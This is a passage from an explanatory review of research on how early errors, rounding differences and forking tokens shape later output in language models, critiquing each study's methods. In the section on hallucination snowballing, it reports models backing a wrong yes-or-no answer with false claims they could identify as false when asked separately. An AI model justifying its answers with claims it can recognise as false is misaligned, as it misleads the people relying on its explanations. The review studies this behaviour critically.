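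Most of the change was a loss of reliability. Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). The score of the good runs fell by 16 percent, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too soon and then relied on it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in the middle. This last finding bears directly on the opening turn, but it doesn't show whether a mistake there does more harm than one elsewhere.

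Setting the temperature to zero hardly helped in split conversations. For GPT-4o, it reduced the gap between good and bad runs from 18 points to 3 when the whole instruction came at once, but the gap in split conversations was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to one-token differences in early turns that grow as the conversation continues. That is plausible, since models are not perfectly repeatable in practice even at temperature zero, but Laban and Hayashi did not test it by changing individual tokens.

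Another of their experiments gives a better idea of how much the history contributes. After the last piece, the user repeated all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o then scored 77 percent, compared with 59 percent without the repetition and 91 percent when it received the same pieces in a fresh conversation. The repetition therefore recovered a little over half of the loss. The model's own answers may have caused the rest, though the longer context and the user's earlier messages could also have contributed.

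The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others, unlike the thinking models in the running-sum task. A model needs only the last total in that task, but it has to use all the earlier turns when an instruction is split up. The reasoning models' answers were also a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, not to a lack of ability. If this is right, a model could go wrong in the first turn because the request was unclear, before it had any text of its own to condition on.

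*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) directly tested how the model's own text affects its later answers. The researchers took finished conversations of the same kind, from five models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replaced every assistant message before the last with "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages and had the model write a new final answer. Over 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100. In a smaller sample the gain was 6.9 points, and it was 6.8 when the replacement text was as long as the original, so shortening the history doesn't explain the gain. The average also combines gains and losses, because some of the deleted messages contained useful work.

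They then replaced one assistant message at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the full instruction. Most replacements left the score unchanged, but in 64 percent of the conversations at least one improved it. That percentage probably overstates the effect of individual messages, because the conversations were chosen for having gone badly and, with about six replacements tried in each, some would have improved by chance. The helpful replacements were spread across the conversations, with no sign that the opening turns always mattered most.

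## How an early false claim affects the rest of an answer

A mistake can also affect the rest of the answer it appears in. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually answered with "yes" or "no" before giving a reason. When the answer was wrong, the models supported it with false claims, many of which they rejected when asked about them separately. Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing.

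### Wrong answers and their justifications

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Questions in the first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had represented a particular state and attended a particular college. Each question in the third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The correct answer was always yes in the first set and always no in the other two.

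For example, when asked whether 9791 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and gave the factors 13 and 751, whose product is 9763. When asked in a new conversation whether 9791 is divisible by 13, and then whether it is divisible by 751, GPT-4 correctly said no both times.

GPT-4 got 83 percent of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60 percent. When asked about their false claims separately, GPT-4 recognised 87 percent of its own as false and ChatGPT 67 percent, though ChatGPT recognised only 37 percent for questions about prime numbers.

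The design makes both sets of figures look somewhat worse than they are. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that favoured the other answer would do much worse than chance. Only about one in nine numbers in the range is prime, so "no" is a reasonable guess for a model that can't work out the answer immediately. In the second stage, every claim tested was false, so a general tendency to say "no" would raise the recognition rate. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with true claims.

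Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced the error rate to 4 percent for GPT-4 and 9 percent for ChatGPT. Most of the original false claims therefore came from answering too soon, not from a lack of ability. But snowballing persisted in the answers that were still wrong. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining mistakes, 55 included a false claim that it could recognise as false when shown it separately.

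### False claims in long factual answers

In Zhang and colleagues' questions, one word determined what the rest of the answer had to support, but a biography contains many claims, most of which don't depend on the first. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied answers of this kind from three families of open models. Claude, with access to web search, split most of the answers into claims and checked whether the search results supported each one. Unsupported claims counted as false.

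The table shows how often a claim was false, depending on whether the claim before it was true or false. It covers only answers that contained both true and false claims, to exclude topics on which a model had no information. The last two columns are calculated from the rates.

| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
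| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points | 2.4 |

Chakrabarti emphasises the ratio, which rises steadily with model size, but the difference and the odds ratio hardly change from 1.7 billion parameters upward. The ratio keeps rising mainly because larger models make fewer false claims after true ones. The smallest model makes false claims after true ones 74 percent of the time, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, which would mean a rate of 100 percent after false ones.

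The table also can't show that one false claim causes the next. In the running-sum experiments on self-conditioning, the researchers chose the mistakes in the history, but here the mistakes arose naturally. Neighbouring claims also often concern the same subject. Suppose half of a biography covers a well-documented career, with 10 percent of claims false, and the other half covers an obscure childhood, with 50 percent false. Even if no claim influences another, a claim is false 43 percent of the time after a false one and 24 percent after a true one, a ratio of 1.8, which is higher than any in the table.

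### Whether larger models are less reliable

Chakrabarti's main conclusion is that larger models are less reliable, because their error rate rises more from the start of an answer to the end. That increase is measured relative to the starting rate, which is much lower for large models. The next table converts it into absolute rates for LongFact++, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. These rates are approximate because the starting rates and the relative increases come from different statistical fits.

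| Model | False at the start | Relative increase | False at the end | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

Even at the end of an answer, the largest model makes far fewer false claims than the smallest does at the start. The false-claim rate rises most, in percentage points, for the 4-billion-parameter model. These results therefore don't support the headline as ordinarily understood.

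The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation, comes from biographies. Qwen3-1.7B's error rate rose by 6 percent in relative terms, but it could not have risen by more than 11 percent because 90 percent of the model's claims were false to begin with. Qwen3-32B's error rate rose by 230 percent, from 14 percent to about 45 percent.

The biographies give some support to Chakrabarti's view. The error rate rose by more percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model than for the smallest ones, and it ended at about 45 percent, compared with about 36 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. The same happened with questions about subjects from real chatbot conversations, where the final rates were about 85 and 70 percent. But these two tests used only 64 and 48 subjects, and the estimates have wide margins of error.

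### Whether later claims are harder

Error rates could also rise because a model states the facts it knows best first and then moves on to ones it knows less well. This would happen even if false claims had no effect on what followed.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this explanation on biographies by GPT-4o. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5 percent in 100-word biographies to 90.5 percent in 500-word ones. To measure the effect of an early mistake, the researchers altered a fact in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and had the model continue from both versions. This lowered the accuracy of the first sentence from 97 to 83 percent. Accuracy in the second sentence fell from 92.0 to 91.5 percent, while accuracy over everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8 to 91.2 percent.

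Zhao and colleagues found that errors in neighbouring claims were only weakly correlated, at about 0.1, and that errors in claims further apart were almost uncorrelated. For a sequence of true and false claims, the correlation between neighbours approximately equals the "difference" in the first table, which was 0.21 for Qwen3-8B. Some of the gap between 0.1 and 0.21 may come from the method, because Zhao and colleagues compared each claim with the average for its own biography, which removes differences between famous and obscure people.

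Their other experiments support the idea that the model runs out of reliable facts. Four hundred words on one part of a person's life were 2.3 to 2.9 points less accurate than the same number of words split between two parts. By contrast, lengthening an earlier section on a different subject from 100 to about 400 words had almost no effect on the accuracy of a section about the person's career.

A wrong date of birth is a mild test, however, because few later facts depend on it. A wrong profession would probably cause more later errors, much as the invented album "Blood Rush" affected the rest of the article about a Slayer song. The study also tested only one model. Even so, it is strong evidence that a rising error rate alone doesn't show that early mistakes spread.

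### Narrowing the disagreement with an oracle

Chakrabarti also tried to test causation by changing the model's next-token probabilities during generation. The method compares the model, $M$, with a larger oracle, $O$, from the same family. For each possible next token $x$, the disagreement is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

It is positive when the model considers a token more likely than the oracle does. Averaging over the model's own probabilities gives

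$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_O)^2}_{\text{squared mean gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{spread}}$$

Suppose the model gives the right birth year a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, while the oracle gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The mean gap in log-probability is 0.30 nats, and its square, 0.09, is much smaller than the variance of 1.00. The gap is usually small, but one time in five the model picks the wrong year, which is ten times less likely under the oracle.

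Chakrabarti calls the variance "decoding risk" and reports that its share of the total grew from 31 to 49 percent as model size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The variance and the squared mean gap both shrank, but the variance shrank more slowly. Chakrabarti also argues that no part of this risk can be determined from the model's own probabilities. That claim is too strong, because expanding the variance gives a term, $\mathrm{Var}[\log p_M]$, that requires no oracle.

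The intervention ran the oracle alongside the model. Where the oracle strongly preferred a token that the model underrated, the software replaced the model's distribution for about two tokens with

$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean gap. The first term in the exponent penalises tokens whose disagreement is far from the mean, in either direction, and the second keeps the average disagreement at $\mu$. Chakrabarti used this constraint to prevent the oracle from simply supplying the answer.

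With the best setting for each of six models, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 35 to 13 percent. Increasing the variance did not help the Qwen and OLMo models, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have worked as well. But the oracle determined when to intervene and which tokens became less likely. Chakrabarti picked the best settings after seeing the results, and four of the six models had only 20 to 23 answers each.

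The intervention does not isolate the effect of an early mistake either. It acted 16 to 48 times per answer on average, so it could prevent later false claims directly. A narrower version acted only between a false claim and the next one. Chakrabarti tested it on cases where the next claim had originally been false too, and it prevented 21 to 60 percent of these second false claims. But because the cases were selected this way, regenerating the second claim without the intervention would also have produced many true claims. For Qwen3-8B, the intervention prevented only 33 to 39 percent of the second false claims, while half of the claims after a false one in the model's mixed answers were true anyway. These figures come from different samples, but the effect is unclear without a comparison that regenerates the claim with no intervention.

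The paper is a single-author preprint from a company called Obviously Wrong, LLC, and no human checked the labels. Nobody appears to have replicated its results. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments earlier and on a different model, so their results are evidence against part of the explanation but not a failed replication.

### Answering before reasoning

Wrongly answering "no" when asked whether a number is prime affects the rest of an answer differently from giving a wrong date of birth in a biography, largely because of the order of the answer. A prime number has no factors other than 1 and itself, so any factorisation given to support the "no" must be false. Most facts about an actor's career remain true even if the biography gives the wrong date of birth.

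Answering first also limits how much computation the model can use for its answer. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so an immediate "yes" or "no" gets only one token's worth. If the reasoning comes first, the model can use its intermediate results. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results that one token's computation is not enough for problems such as finding a route through a network, assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory. These results concern problems that can grow without limit, so they don't prove that one token's computation is too little for a particular four-digit number or a map of 14 cities.

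Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, compared prompts that asked for the answer first with prompts that asked for the reasoning first. In a small test with GPT-3.5, the two prompts produced contradictory answers to 7 of 30 questions. With a Claude model, asking for the answer first led to the false claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, although the model answered correctly without that instruction.

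A model can reason correctly after giving a wrong answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a short prompt that told the model to reason first, it recommended driving in all 20 trials. A longer prompt from Jo's interview-coaching product included the same reasoning steps but also the instruction "Lead with specifics". With that prompt, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another. In one case it recommended walking and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash. This is weak evidence about the general effect of answering before reasoning, since Jo used one question and the two prompts differed in many other ways.

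### Whether exposure bias is necessary

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for snowballing. One is that training teaches models to write text consistent with what comes before, and the other is exposure bias. The explanations differ because a model could learn consistency perfectly from real text and still support a wrong answer.

Exposure bias can't explain a wrong first word, just as it can't explain a wrong first node in the path-star task. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason why false claims arise without it. It proves that models fitted to entirely true text can still be expected to produce falsehoods when the facts follow no learnable pattern. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. A perfect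 model would avoid these errors but would need an impractical amount of data. The argument treats each output as a whole, so it doesn't predict how errors cluster within an answer.

After a wrong answer, human-written text also tends to continue with a justification. Writers who say that a number isn't prime often go on to give its factors. If they notice a mistake, they usually delete it before publishing, so training text contains relatively few answers that change from "no" to "yes". A perfect model of published text might therefore defend a wrong answer too. But a careful writer who tried to factorise 9791 would discover the mistake. Nobody has measured how often writers justify a wrong answer and how often they correct it, so it is unknown how much of the snowballing is excess sensitivity.

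False text can also lower accuracy when the model didn't write it. *PHRBench* (2026) added either true or false background information to 460 questions about science and programming. Across 18 models, accuracy was on average 7.7 points lower with the false information. Larger models often lost more points, but they also had more correct answers to lose. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model lost 4 points and the largest lost 8, about 15 percent of each model's correct answers. In the Qwen3 family, however, the loss rose from 5 percent of correct answers for the 8-billion-parameter model to 19 percent for the 235-billion-parameter model.

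Chakrabarti's data give a rough estimate of how much of the model's dependence on a false claim could be excess. The oracle scores each token after the same false claim, so the mean gap excludes any dependence on that claim that the model and the oracle share. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 0.29 nats just before the first false claim, rose to 1.19 at the claim and settled at 0.38 within a few tokens. The lasting increase of about 30 percent could come from the false claim or from the answer moving on to less familiar facts.

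## How one changed token redirects the whole output

The false claims in those experiments changed a whole fact, but a much smaller difference can also lead to a different answer. Rounding errors differ slightly from run to run and occasionally change a token, even when the runs use the same model, the same prompt and greedy decoding, and so should produce identical outputs. Rounding error is about the smallest disturbance possible in a language model, so it is useful for tracing a difference between outputs from its start.

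### Rounding errors and near-ties

Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision. The 32-bit format fp32 keeps 24 binary digits of each number, while bf16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only 8. With so few digits, the order of an addition can change its result. If the computer rounds every partial sum to bf16, then

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

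because bf16 can't store 257. Software that runs language models usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers up. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times.

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured the effect on GPT-2 with three prompts. They ran each prompt once on its own and once in a batch of 32, and generated 128 tokens with greedy decoding. The two outputs were the same for all three prompts in fp32 but diverged for all three in bf16.

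| Score gap between the two best first tokens | First different token | Different tokens out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | 14 | 91 |
| 0.579 | 4 | 119 |
| 2.200 | 9 | 116 |

The prompt with the smallest gap between the top two candidates for the first token was the last to diverge, so the size of that gap did not predict when the outputs would diverge. Three prompts are too few to establish where divergence typically begins. The last column exaggerates how different the texts were because it compares them position by position. If one output has an extra word, every later token can count as different even when the sentences are otherwise the same.

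As long as both runs choose the same tokens, the difference between them exists only in the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to a prediction. It becomes visible when it changes which token has the highest probability. If the total variation distance between the two runs' next-token distributions is $d$, the leading token can lose at most $d$ and the runner-up can gain at most $d$. A greedy choice can therefore flip only if

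$$p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}} \le 2d$$

If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a distance of 0.005 may be enough to flip their order. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the distance would have to be at least 0.425. At the three splits in bf16, the distances were between 0.09 and 0.12, large enough to close a gap of about 0.2. After the flip, the prefixes differ by a whole token, so even perfect arithmetic from then on would not bring the runs back together.

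Kasa and colleagues focused mainly on classifiers, which sort a text into categories and never take their own predictions as input. In fp32, changing the batch size changed none of 226,104 labels. In bf16, it changed 30.6 percent of labels when the two best scores were within 0.01 of each other, but only 0.18 percent when they were at least 0.25 apart. The same rounding errors affect generated text more because a long output is likely to reach a near-tie between candidate tokens eventually, and the token chosen there becomes part of every later prefix.

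### How a difference stays hidden

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added a tiny random change to the numbers that represent the prompt in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, then tracked its effect on the model's activations under greedy decoding. In about 90 percent of pairs, the original and altered runs began with the same tokens, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Once one token differed, the distance jumped to about its maximum within a few steps.

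The researchers also tested how the difference survives until that point by varying the window of recent tokens available to attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets the computation for one token use the tokens before it. With a window of one token, the runs never split. With a very small window, they split almost immediately. With a medium window, they stayed together permanently, because identical generated tokens filled the window and the altered prompt fell outside it. With a large window, the altered prompt remained available and the runs did split, though later than with a very small window.

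A difference in the prompt can have its first visible effect long after the prompt ends, but only while the model still has access to the prompt. New rounding errors arise with every token, so a short context window would not remove them.

### The same model in different programs

Like batch size, the program used to run a model can change its output. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in six such programs. They used greedy decoding and 16-bit arithmetic, and processed one request at a time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most combinations of model and program gave exactly the same score in all twelve repetitions, but the score often changed with the program. The largest gap was for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, which scored 78.5 percent in Transformers, the reference program,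 and 61.9 percent in Ollama. Its answers in the two programs differed on 27 percent of the problems.

Rounding is unlikely to account for most of that gap. Three of the other programs scored within 0.3 points of the reference on the same test, despite their own shortcuts and rounding errors. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this model's outputs were over 9,000 tokens shorter on average in Ollama than in Transformers. Pape and colleagues trace the differences between programs partly to numerical effects and partly to default settings that alter the probabilities before the program picks a token. A different default changes the decoding rule, so its effect on scores is weak evidence of how sensitive the model is to tiny disturbances.

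On GPQA, the output of Llama 3.1 8B in Ollama first differed from the reference output as early as the 12th token. No program was best for every model and test. On a coding test, the DeepSeek model did better in vLLM (25.1 percent) than in the reference program (20.6 percent). Across the tests, programs disagreed on more answers than the differences in their scores would indicate, because some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

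### Agents that begin in the same way

An early split matters more when the model is an agent, which works in a loop of calling software tools and reading their results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. They combined three models with two sets of tools and two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times. For two of the models, they report where pairs of runs on the same problem first differed:

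| Model | Median first split with sampling | Median first split at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | token 5 | token 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | token 9 | token 32 |

Early splits are expected with sampling, so they are not evidence of sensitivity. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two independent draws match only 38 percent of the time, even when those probabilities are exact. The splits at temperature 0 are more informative, since greedy decoding should have produced identical runs. If the chance of a split were the same at every token, a median split at token 56 would imply a 1.2 percent chance per token, and only about one pair in 500 would still agree after 500 tokens.

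The same agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten runs, and temperature 0 did not make it more stable. Results on individual problems varied far more, because lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out in the overall score. At temperature 0 with one set of tools, Devstral-2 solved 35.4 percent of the problems per attempt, but 60.3 percent at least once in five attempts. Rounding may not be the only cause, because Devstral-2 ran on its developer's servers and the tools can return different results.

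Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same task, which was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, handles lists that are split into pages. Both runs wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched one file whose location it had assumed, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

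This example illustrates how a small change in wording can lead to a different action, but it doesn't establish that token 94 decided the result. The model solved only about 16 percent of all problems with these settings, and two runs that began with identical wording for much longer could also have ended differently. Measuring the token's effect would require running the agent many times from each version and comparing the success rates.

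### Resampling from every token

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison at every position in an answer to find forking tokens, positions where choosing a different token substantially changes the distribution of final outcomes.

They first had GPT-3.5 write one answer with greedy decoding, which they call the base path. At each position, they considered up to ten tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 5 percent. They put each of these tokens in turn after the preceding text and generated 30 continuations. A second model then extracted the final answer from every continuation. Let $o_{t,w}$ be the distribution of final answers when token $w$ is at position $t$. The distribution before the model has chosen that token is the average over the candidates:

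$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. Position $t$ is a fork if $o_{t,w}$ differs greatly between likely tokens $w$, whereas the choice of token hardly matters if $o_{t,w}$ is about the same for all of them.

In one example, the model first had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct final answer, Robin Tunney, was also the most likely at the start, with a probability of roughly 40 percent. At token 34, the base path named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. From then on, nearly all the probability was on Mia Sara. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" at that position led to completely different final answers.

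It may seem odd that greedy decoding moved away from the most likely final answer, but it chooses between tokens, not answers. Suppose that "Mia" had a probability of 0.45, "Robin" 0.40 and other names 0.15. Suppose also that "Mia" led to Mia Sara 98 percent of the time, "Robin" to Robin Tunney 95 percent of the time, and the other names to Robin Tunney half the time. Before the choice,

$$P(\text{Tunney}) = 0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.455 \qquad P(\text{Sara}) = 0.45 \times 0.98 = 0.441$$

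Greedy decoding still picks "Mia", and the probability of Mia Sara jumps from 44 to 98 percent.

To find such jumps automatically, Bigelow and colleagues calculated how far $o_t$ had moved from the distribution at the start. They fitted a series of straight lines to this curve and estimated where it broke. An answer counted as having a change point if the curve was at least nine times as likely to have a break as to have none. They analysed 30 answers for each of seven tasks. Change points appeared in none of the answers when the model tracked whether a coin was heads or tails, in 43 percent for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and in 63 percent when the model joined the last letters of several names.

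Some forks occurred at tokens that seem unimportant. In one mathematics problem, the correct answer was the most likely result at the start. An opening bracket then made a wrong answer the most likely, while an alternative token favoured a different wrong answer.

A second measure includes alternatives that the base path did not take. Let $h_t$ be the total probability, at position $t$, of the tokens that would move the distribution of answers by more than a set threshold. The chance of sampling a whole answer without choosing any of them is

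$$S = \prod_t (1 - h_t)$$

The preprint gives the formula for $S$ as $1 - \prod_t h_t$, which would rise with length, but its graphs show $S$ falling. For a question with two possible answers, the threshold that Bigelow and colleagues used would require a shift of more than 42 percentage points. Even so, $S$ averaged only 13 to 33 percent, depending on the task. A small risk at each token can make $S$ this low. If $h_t$ is 2 percent at each of 80 tokens, $S$ is 20 percent.

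These figures may overstate how sharp the forks are. Bigelow and colleagues weighted each sampled continuation by its probability, which counts probability twice because sampling already produces likely continuations more often. A few short or predictable continuations could then dominate the average, which would make the model look more certain than it is and make the results noisier. The study also tested only GPT-3.5.

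The method is expensive, requiring about a million tokens for each base path, or $2 at GPT-3.5's prices. The cost grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, because a longer answer has more positions to test and more text to generate from each. With two candidates per position and 30 continuations each, a 100-token answer needs about 300,000 generated tokens. A 10,000-token reasoning trace would need about 3 billion, which would cost $6,000 at the same price. Analyzing a modern reasoning model's output would therefore require skipping most positions or taking far fewer samples.

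### Whether text generation is chaotic

Because tiny differences can have large effects, some researchers describe language models as chaotic. In the study of dynamical systems, the usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. If $\Delta_0$ is the size of the difference at the start and $\Delta_t$ its size after $t$ steps, it is

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty}\Big[\lim_{\Delta_0 \to 0} \frac{\ln \Delta_t - \ln \Delta_0}{t}\Big]$$

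When the exponent is positive, differences grow exponentially. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a difference becomes about 22,000 times larger in 100 steps. A chaotic system must also stay within limits and never settle into a repeating cycle.

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) introduced a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*. It treats the network's layers as time steps. They changed a single activation in a 40-layer Qwen model and measured the effect on the next layer. Their published example uses the input "Cats are animals". The change tended to shrink in the early layers and grow in the later ones. But a network has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so growth from layer to layer doesn't show that differences grow as the text gets longer. Li and colleagues also define an exponent for generated tokens but report no measurements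 of it.

The paper presents a second experiment as evidence of sensitivity to initial conditions. Setting the smallest 5 percent of activations to zero in every layer reduced accuracy on Chinese multiple-choice questions by more than 20 percent. But this disturbs the network repeatedly instead of making one small change at the start, and repeated disturbance can reduce accuracy even in a system that isn't chaotic.

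Jaca and colleagues tried to measure how the distance between the original and altered runs grows over generated tokens by fitting an exponential curve to it. The fit was generally poor because the distance jumped instead of growing smoothly, and they concluded that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate. Instead, they propose counting the tokens before two runs first differ.

The definition first shrinks the initial difference toward zero. For an output of any fixed length, a small enough difference changes no token unless two tokens are exactly tied, so the runs contain the same text and differ only in their activations. In a transformer, differences in activations can't build up from token to token without limit, because only the chosen token is fed back into the first layer and a difference in the prompt passes through the same number of layers however long the text becomes. Jaca and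 colleagues found that attention in each layer can amplify a difference by a factor roughly proportional to the square root of the text's length. Multiplying a fixed number of these factors gives a power of the length, which grows more slowly than any exponential. If that scaling continues to hold as the text grows, the exponent can't be positive.

A difference of realistic size does eventually change a token, but the estimate then depends mostly on when that happens. If the distance jumps from 0.0001 to 1 at step 10, the formula gives $\ln(10{,}000)/10 = 0.92$. If the same jump comes at step 100, it gives 0.092. With a starting difference of 0.00000001 and a jump to 1 at step 100, it gives 0.18. None of these numbers measures a steady rate of growth. Rounding also sets a lower limit on the differences researchers can test. Jaca and colleagues found that, below a certain size, making the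 initial change smaller no longer reduced its effect, because rounding error was larger than the change.

The other evidence is indirect. The activations briefly returned to similar states, as some chaotic systems do, and occupied far fewer dimensions than were available. Coherent text could produce both patterns by staying on a topic and returning to it later. "Chaotic" is a reasonable informal description of outputs that diverge unpredictably, but nobody has shown that generation is chaotic in the mathematical sense.

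### Repetition loops

Under greedy decoding, outputs with different openings can also end up the same. Suppose a model uses only the last word to choose the next one, producing "cat" after "my" or "the", "sat" after "cat", "on" after "sat", and "the" after "on". Outputs that begin with "my" and "sat" will both repeat "the cat sat on" forever, and the opening affects only how soon they enter that loop.

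A real model uses far more of the preceding text, but the same argument applies if its context has a maximum length and the software drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one. The number of possible contexts is then finite. With exact arithmetic, greedy decoding always continues a given context in the same way, so the output must eventually return to an earlier context and repeat from there. Strictly speaking, such a system can't be chaotic. This has no practical importance for a long context, because with 50,000 possible tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token contexts has 4,699 digits.

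Actual loops begin much sooner because repetition makes further repetition more likely, as in GPT-2's repeated sentence about the naval blockade. Jaca and colleagues also cite a study in which paraphrasing by language models settled into a repeating cycle, with less varied wording. In the two-state example of error growth, a loop is an abnormal state with a recovery rate near zero. The output hardly depends on its opening if most openings lead to the same loop, but the difference between openings becomes permanent if each leads to its own.

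### Different branches and worse branches

Forking tokens alone are not evidence of exposure bias, because a perfect model would have them too. In a detective story, for example, the murderer's name affects the rest of the plot, and a perfect model that samples from its probabilities would write different names in different runs.

The equation for $o_t$ shows that the probability of a final answer before each choice equals its average probability after the choice. If an answer starts at 40 percent, sampling must eventually take it to 0 or 100 percent, because the finished text either contains that answer or doesn't. The squared changes along the way add up to $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ on average, however good the model is. This uncertainty may resolve in many small steps or in one large one, and a forking token is a position where much of it resolves at once.

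The same averaging means that a low success rate after one token doesn't show that sampling at the fork reduced accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time. At a fork, it chooses token A 60 percent of the time and is then right in 90 percent of cases. It chooses token B the other 40 percent of the time and is then right in 15 percent of cases. The average is still 60 percent, so sampling at the fork has not made the model less accurate overall.

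Judging whether a branch is worse than it should be requires comparing it with text from outside the model. If real text with the second token also reaches the right answer 15 percent of the time, perhaps because the token states a false fact, the model is behaving as a perfect model would. If real text reaches the right answer 70 percent of the time, the model recovers too rarely, which would be excess sensitivity but not necessarily exposure bias. One could test for exposure bias by repeating the prefix-swapping comparison on this branch, taking the next 20 tokens either from the model or from real text. A larger error after the model's own tokens would support exposure bias. The studies of rounding, agents and forking tokens did not make this comparison.

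Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a language model might change a story's plot to fit an accidental word, such as "hole" instead of "hotel", whereas a person telling the story would not. This difference is plausible for speech, but a character in published writing who wakes up in a hole is almost always there because the author intended it, so a perfect model of published text would continue the story with the hole. The word is good evidence of a plan only if whoever wrote it had one, as with the expert's choice of box in the prize-and-frog example.

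Some results do show worse outcomes. With one set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of the software problems at temperature 1 but only 20.4 percent at temperature 0. The averaging argument doesn't apply here because decoding at temperature 0 is greedy and doesn't sample. Greedy text may have led the model into situations that were rare in its training, as exposure bias predicts, or the most likely first step may often have been a poor one, as with "Mia". Devstral-2 scored about the same at temperature 0 as at its usual temperature of 0.2, but that is a much smaller change.

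At one of the forks that Bigelow and colleagues found, the model made a clear error. In a physics question, the base path contained an equation whose result is 8.9, the correct answer. The model then wrote 9.8, perhaps because that is the familiar figure for gravity on Earth. At the deciding token, it gave "9" a probability of 54 percent and "8" only 29 percent. A perfect model of competent physics writing would have favoured "8", so this is a modelling error, but the model may simply be bad at arithmetic. Putting the same equation in the prompt as part of a textbook passage would test this directly. If the model still wrote 9.8, its own text would not be the cause.

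## Separating the direct effect of a reworded prompt from the effect of feedback

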